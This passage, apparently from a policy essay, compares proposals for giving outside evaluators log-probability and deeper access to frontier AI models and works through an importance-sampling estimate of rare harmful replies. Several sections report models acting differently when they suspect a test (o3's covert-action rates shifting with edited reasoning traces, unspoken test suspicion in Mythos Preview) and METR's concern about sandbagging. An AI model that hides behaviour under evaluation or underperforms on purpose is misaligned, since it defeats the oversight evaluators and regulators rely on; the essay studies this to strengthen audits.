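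Even an evaluator who shows this may not get enough access. A provider could argue that a list of the five most likely tokens counts as raw output, and the appendix doesn't address scoring supplied text. A signatory can also skip external evaluation if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment, or if an early search for qualified evaluators fails.

Other parts of the Code would help with a large statistical test. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. It also forbids signatories from storing or analysing an external evaluator's inputs and outputs without permission.

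AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, is more general. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". This wording adapts to the task better than a fixed list would. For example, text-only access is plainly insufficient for evaluating the probability of a supplied text. But the standard binds only those who adopt it, and a provider and an evaluator can disagree about what is sufficient as easily as about what is appropriate.

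### Where the proposals place log-probabilities

Researchers have tried to make such terms concrete by sorting access into kinds or levels. Black-box access usually means access to text only, sometimes with reasoning traces. White-box access includes the weights and the model's internal activity, and grey-box access covers anything in between.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat log-probability access as a separate level between black-box access and access to the weights. They argue that auditors should get at least black-box access because it produces evidence about the actual system and allows the same test to be used on models with different designs. They add that black-box access is not always enough and that auditors may also need more, such as log-probabilities.

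*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts log-probabilities as grey-box access and argues for deeper access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit justifies. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines the security of such access for RUSI, a British defence and security institute, in a project that Google supported.

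| Proposal | Place of log-probabilities | Recommended minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Cen and Alur | Between black-box access and weights | Black-box access |
| Casper and colleagues | Grey-box | More access where an audit needs more scrutiny |
| Charnock and colleagues | Output tokens in the second of three levels, full logits in the third | First level |
| Brundage and colleagues | Logits in the lowest of four levels | Lowest level, with the second as a near-term goal for leading companies |
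| Hurel and colleagues | Second of three levels | None |
| Apollo Research | Not on its list of minimum access | Raw reasoning traces, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, activations |

The proposals agree less than they appear to in the table. Hurel and colleagues took their three levels from Charnock and colleagues, so those two proposals aren't independent. Brundage and colleagues include logits in the typical access for an audit that is "achievable now", but elsewhere in the same paper they describe black-box sampling as the minimum and say that greater assurance will probably require output logits.

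Charnock and colleagues call their second level "clearly within reach" and equate it with the state of the art under the Code. As evidence that companies can provide log-probabilities, they cite OpenAI, which did so in 2023. This shows that the feature is technically easy to provide, but OpenAI has since removed it from its strongest models. If the state of the art means what providers currently offer, providers can lower the standard by withdrawing features.

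Charnock and colleagues' distinction between log-probabilities (their second level) and full logits (their third) is also not entirely clear. A complete list of log-probabilities is as useful as full logits, so the two levels differ in how many values the provider returns at each position. The Code lists logits next to reasoning traces, which Charnock and colleagues place in their first level.

None of these definitions lists scoring supplied text as a separate permission. The second level of access is therefore enough for a multiple-choice test, but not for detecting a leaked benchmark or for importance sampling. Full logits and prefill would make those two possible, but the provider would then reveal tens of thousands of values at each position where the evaluator needs only one.

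This gap may exist partly because researchers had not settled what they needed. Hurel and colleagues report that Bucknall and Trager noted in a 2023 study that there was "little clarity regarding the functionality that would be most useful for researchers".

### The case for access to internals

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that a model's output is weak evidence if the model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. Log-probabilities have the same weakness, because they describe what the model would write in that test. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply with probability one in a million when it suspects a test and one in a thousand when it doesn't. Even a perfectly precise measurement would return one in a million if the model recognised the test.

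The effect occurs in at least some models. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the reasoning traces of the model o3. Removing passages where o3 considered that it might be in a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

Reading the traces does not reveal every case of suspicion. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of its model Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken suspicion at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated suspicion. Apollo Research therefore asks for activations as well as traces. It also wants outside evaluators to be able to use any method a developer has found for suppressing a model's suspicion by altering its internal activity.

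In Casper and colleagues' list of auditing techniques, access to probabilities adds only one technique to those possible with text, which is an attack that uses the probabilities to search for a harmful prompt. Access to weights, gradients and activations adds several, including stronger attacks, the study of internal mechanisms, and fine-tuning to bring out dormant abilities. The list omits estimating rare failures and testing for leaked benchmarks, so it understates the value of probabilities. It is probably still right to rank access to weights higher, because anyone with the weights can compute the probabilities.

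An interface could return a model's activations without offering a way to score a text, so a provider that met every item on Apollo Research's list might still leave an evaluator unable to estimate a rare failure rate. Access to internals can help evaluators judge whether a test result reflects the model's normal behaviour, while log-probabilities let them measure behaviour too rare to sample.

Apollo Research also proposes a parity rule. If a developer's own evaluators used some kind of access, outside evaluators should get its functional equivalent, unless the developer can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well. The rule could cover log-probabilities even though they aren't mentioned in it. For example, Jones and colleagues forecast rare failures by scoring fixed sentences with Claude models. A developer that used such forecasts to justify a release would have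 to offer outsiders the same scoring or an equivalent.

### What outside evaluators have received

Little information about evaluators' access is public. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually negotiate each arrangement separately, under strict confidentiality, so an evaluator may have had log-probabilities without being able to mention it.

Charnock and colleagues describe several kinds of non-public access that evaluators had to 2025 models, but none included log-probabilities. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, could read reasoning traces, and OpenAI told it that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results. OpenAI and Anthropic gave government institutes in Britain and the United States several versions of their safety filters, along with the filters' scores, details of how the safeguards worked and lists of known vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues knew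 of no outside evaluator who had tested a closed model with white-box access.

Evaluators have said that such limits affect their conclusions. In its report on o3, which the Future of Life Institute quotes, METR warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning deliberate underperformance by the model. METR also said it had limited access to information important for interpreting the results. The institute concludes that METR could not have detected sandbagging without access to the model's internal reasoning.

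By May 2026 pre-release access still depended on companies' consent, according to Apollo Research. In its work on o3, Apollo could rewrite the model's reasoning, which no ordinary commercial interface allows. Companies have given people they trusted this kind of access, as well as lists of known vulnerabilities, which are arguably more dangerous in the wrong hands than the probabilities of a few thousand replies. Secrecy alone therefore probably doesn't explain why log-probabilities are missing from these arrangements. Evaluators may not have asked for them, or may have spent their limited time on tests that need only text.

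### Objections and replies

Security is the objection to log-probability access with the most evidence behind it, because log-probabilities can reveal a model's width and number format. Charnock and colleagues accept this concern and add that an evaluator who works for several companies could pass knowledge from one to another, even by accident.

Hurel and colleagues rated such risks in workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They rated queries and their outputs as a medium risk for theft of the model and a low risk for reconstructing how the developer built it. Overall, queries and outputs were one of the two least risky kinds of access. But the ratings cover text, reasoning traces and logits together, so they don't show how much risk logits add for a company that already sells the text. The category's only high rating is for bypassing safeguards, which an attacker can do with text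 alone.

Evaluators and providers have three main ways to reduce these risks:

- *On-site work.* Evaluators use the provider's premises or monitored devices, and take away only agreed results. Brundage and colleagues compare this to the "clean rooms" in which a company's potential buyers study its confidential records. They also want the provider to be unable to watch the tests, which is harder to arrange on its own premises.
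- *Secure enclaves.* These are isolated areas of a chip that keep the model hidden from the evaluator and the test hidden from the provider. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system of this kind, but only on small models outside commercial use, as Brundage and colleagues report. Charnock and colleagues add that all parties have to be online at the same time.
- *Research interfaces.* Selected evaluators get extra functions through an API, as Bucknall and Trager recommended for logits, while the weights stay on the provider's servers.

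A research interface is probably enough for log-probabilities. On-site work and enclaves are most useful for protecting weights, which someone could copy and run elsewhere. A set of log-probabilities is much less valuable, and a provider can limit requests, round the values and make the evaluator liable for leaks. On-site work still makes sense if an evaluator needs full logits, because the evaluator could leave the raw values on site.

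Some security measures conflict with the evaluation's independence. Hurel and colleagues recommend that providers log evaluators' sessions and review the pattern of their queries. But the Code forbids providers from storing or analysing test inputs and outputs without permission, and the Commission can have logging turned off. A contract could let the provider record the time and size of each request but not its content, which would still expose an attempt to extract millions of values.

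Cost is a weaker objection to log-probabilities than to deeper access. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit at their lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and one at the second level $1 million or more. Most of the difference comes from months of extra work on documents, interviews and company practices. Log-probabilities mainly add the cost of engineering work to expose them and staff time to support their use, and they can save money by replacing large numbers of samples. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint one person to deal with evaluators and adopt standard terms, to avoid negotiating each arrangement from scratch.

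The industry's position leaves companies free to decide when to use third-party assessments. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents leading developers, says its members use them "where appropriate" to complement internal ones. While lobbying on the AI Act in 2021, Google asserted that there would always be better ways to verify a system than access to source code, such as checking its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated, and the final Act lets the Commission request source code.

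**Unsettled norms** are a third reason for caution. Hurel and colleagues observe that there is no shared international standard for third-party access, and a company may not want to set a precedent that later rules contradict. Even when a rule exists, it can still leave requirements unclear. Cen and Alur describe a New York City law requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools. The city's detailed guidance calls for enough data to be "statistically significant" but doesn't specify a statistical model, so two auditors could follow the law and reach different conclusions.

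Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The parties first agree on the claim, the evidence that would refute it and the acceptable rate of false alarms. They can then calculate what access the auditor needs.

### A request for one tail-risk estimate

Suppose a provider claims that its new model gives a harmful reply to each of 300 listed requests at most once in 100,000 tries. If every rate were exactly at that limit, testing each request at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 15 false alarms. The parties therefore agree to test each request at a level of 1 in 6,000, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below about 5%.

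By plain sampling, estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 10% takes ten million replies to each request, or three billion in total. The evaluator proposes importance sampling, with two calls for each reply:

1. The model writes a 20-token opening under a system prompt that encourages it to comply. The interface returns the opening's total log-probability, Q.
2. The evaluator supplies the same opening under the ordinary prompt. The interface returns its total log-probability there, P, and the model finishes the reply.

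A harmful reply then counts with weight exp(P − Q). If 40% of the replies are harmful and the logarithm of the probability ratio varies by 0.2 per token, 500 replies per request give a standard error just under 10%. An estimate above about 1.4 in 100,000 would contradict the provider's claim. The evaluator could ask for the following:

| Item | Request | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring supplied text | The total log-probability of any opening of up to 20 tokens after any prompt, with the opening supplied as token numbers | The same text can break into different tokens, which would change its probability |
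| Continuation | The model continues the reply from the supplied opening | Only the opening then enters the weight |
| Top-k | No alternatives (k = 0), but a total that includes every supplied token, however unlikely | Compliant openings often contain tokens outside the top 20 |
| Numerical precision | The provider adds up exact values and rounds only the total, to the nearest 0.01 | Rounding then changes a weight by at most about 1% |
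| Sampling | Temperature 1, no top-p or other cut, and no added noise | The openings have to follow the distribution that Q describes |
| Reasoning traces | The same permissions inside the raw trace, with reasoning switched on, and the full text of every trace | The decision to comply may happen in the trace |
| Model version | One frozen set of weights, tokenizer, number format, system prompt and filters, with notice before any change | The evaluator can't combine results from different versions |
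| Query volume | 572,000 calls within ten days, at 40 a minute or more | The calculation below |
| Records | The provider logs the time and size of each call but not its content, and the evaluator deletes individual totals after an agreed period | Neither side keeps more than it needs |

The main test takes 300,000 calls. Trying ten versions of the encouraging prompt on 30 of the requests, with 100 replies each, adds 60,000. To check the method against plain sampling, the evaluator also draws 10,000 ordinary replies to each of 20 requests with estimated rates near 1 in 1,000 or higher, which adds 200,000. Scoring 1,000 openings ten times each to measure random fluctuation takes 10,000 calls, and rescoring 200 fixed openings every day to detect a change in the model takes 2,000.

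This is nearly six times the 100,000 calls enough for a multiple-choice test and a test for leaked benchmarks. It is still far too few to work out a model width of 4,096, because each call returns at most one rounded total. However, an evaluator who misused the access might learn the model's number format.

The reply texts matter as much as the numbers, because one grading mistake can ruin an estimate. Harmless replies in this test have an average weight of about 1.7. If the grader wrongly flags one in a sample of 500, the estimated rate rises by about 0.003, more than 300 times the provider's claimed limit. People should therefore check every flagged reply with a large weight.

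A Commission decision could include every row of the request, since Article 2 covers components, conditions and minimum speeds. An evaluator relying on the Code would cite the figure of three billion replies as evidence that the access is necessary.

The provider is most likely to resist the row on reasoning traces. OpenAI's project with Apollo Research is a precedent for editing them, although it involved a close partner and an older model. If the provider refuses, the evaluator can run the same test with reasoning switched off, but the report would then have to state that the estimate does not apply to the model with reasoning on. If the model always reasons, the evaluator could use only plain sampling, and 10,000 replies to a request can rule out only rates above about 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the limit the provider claimed.
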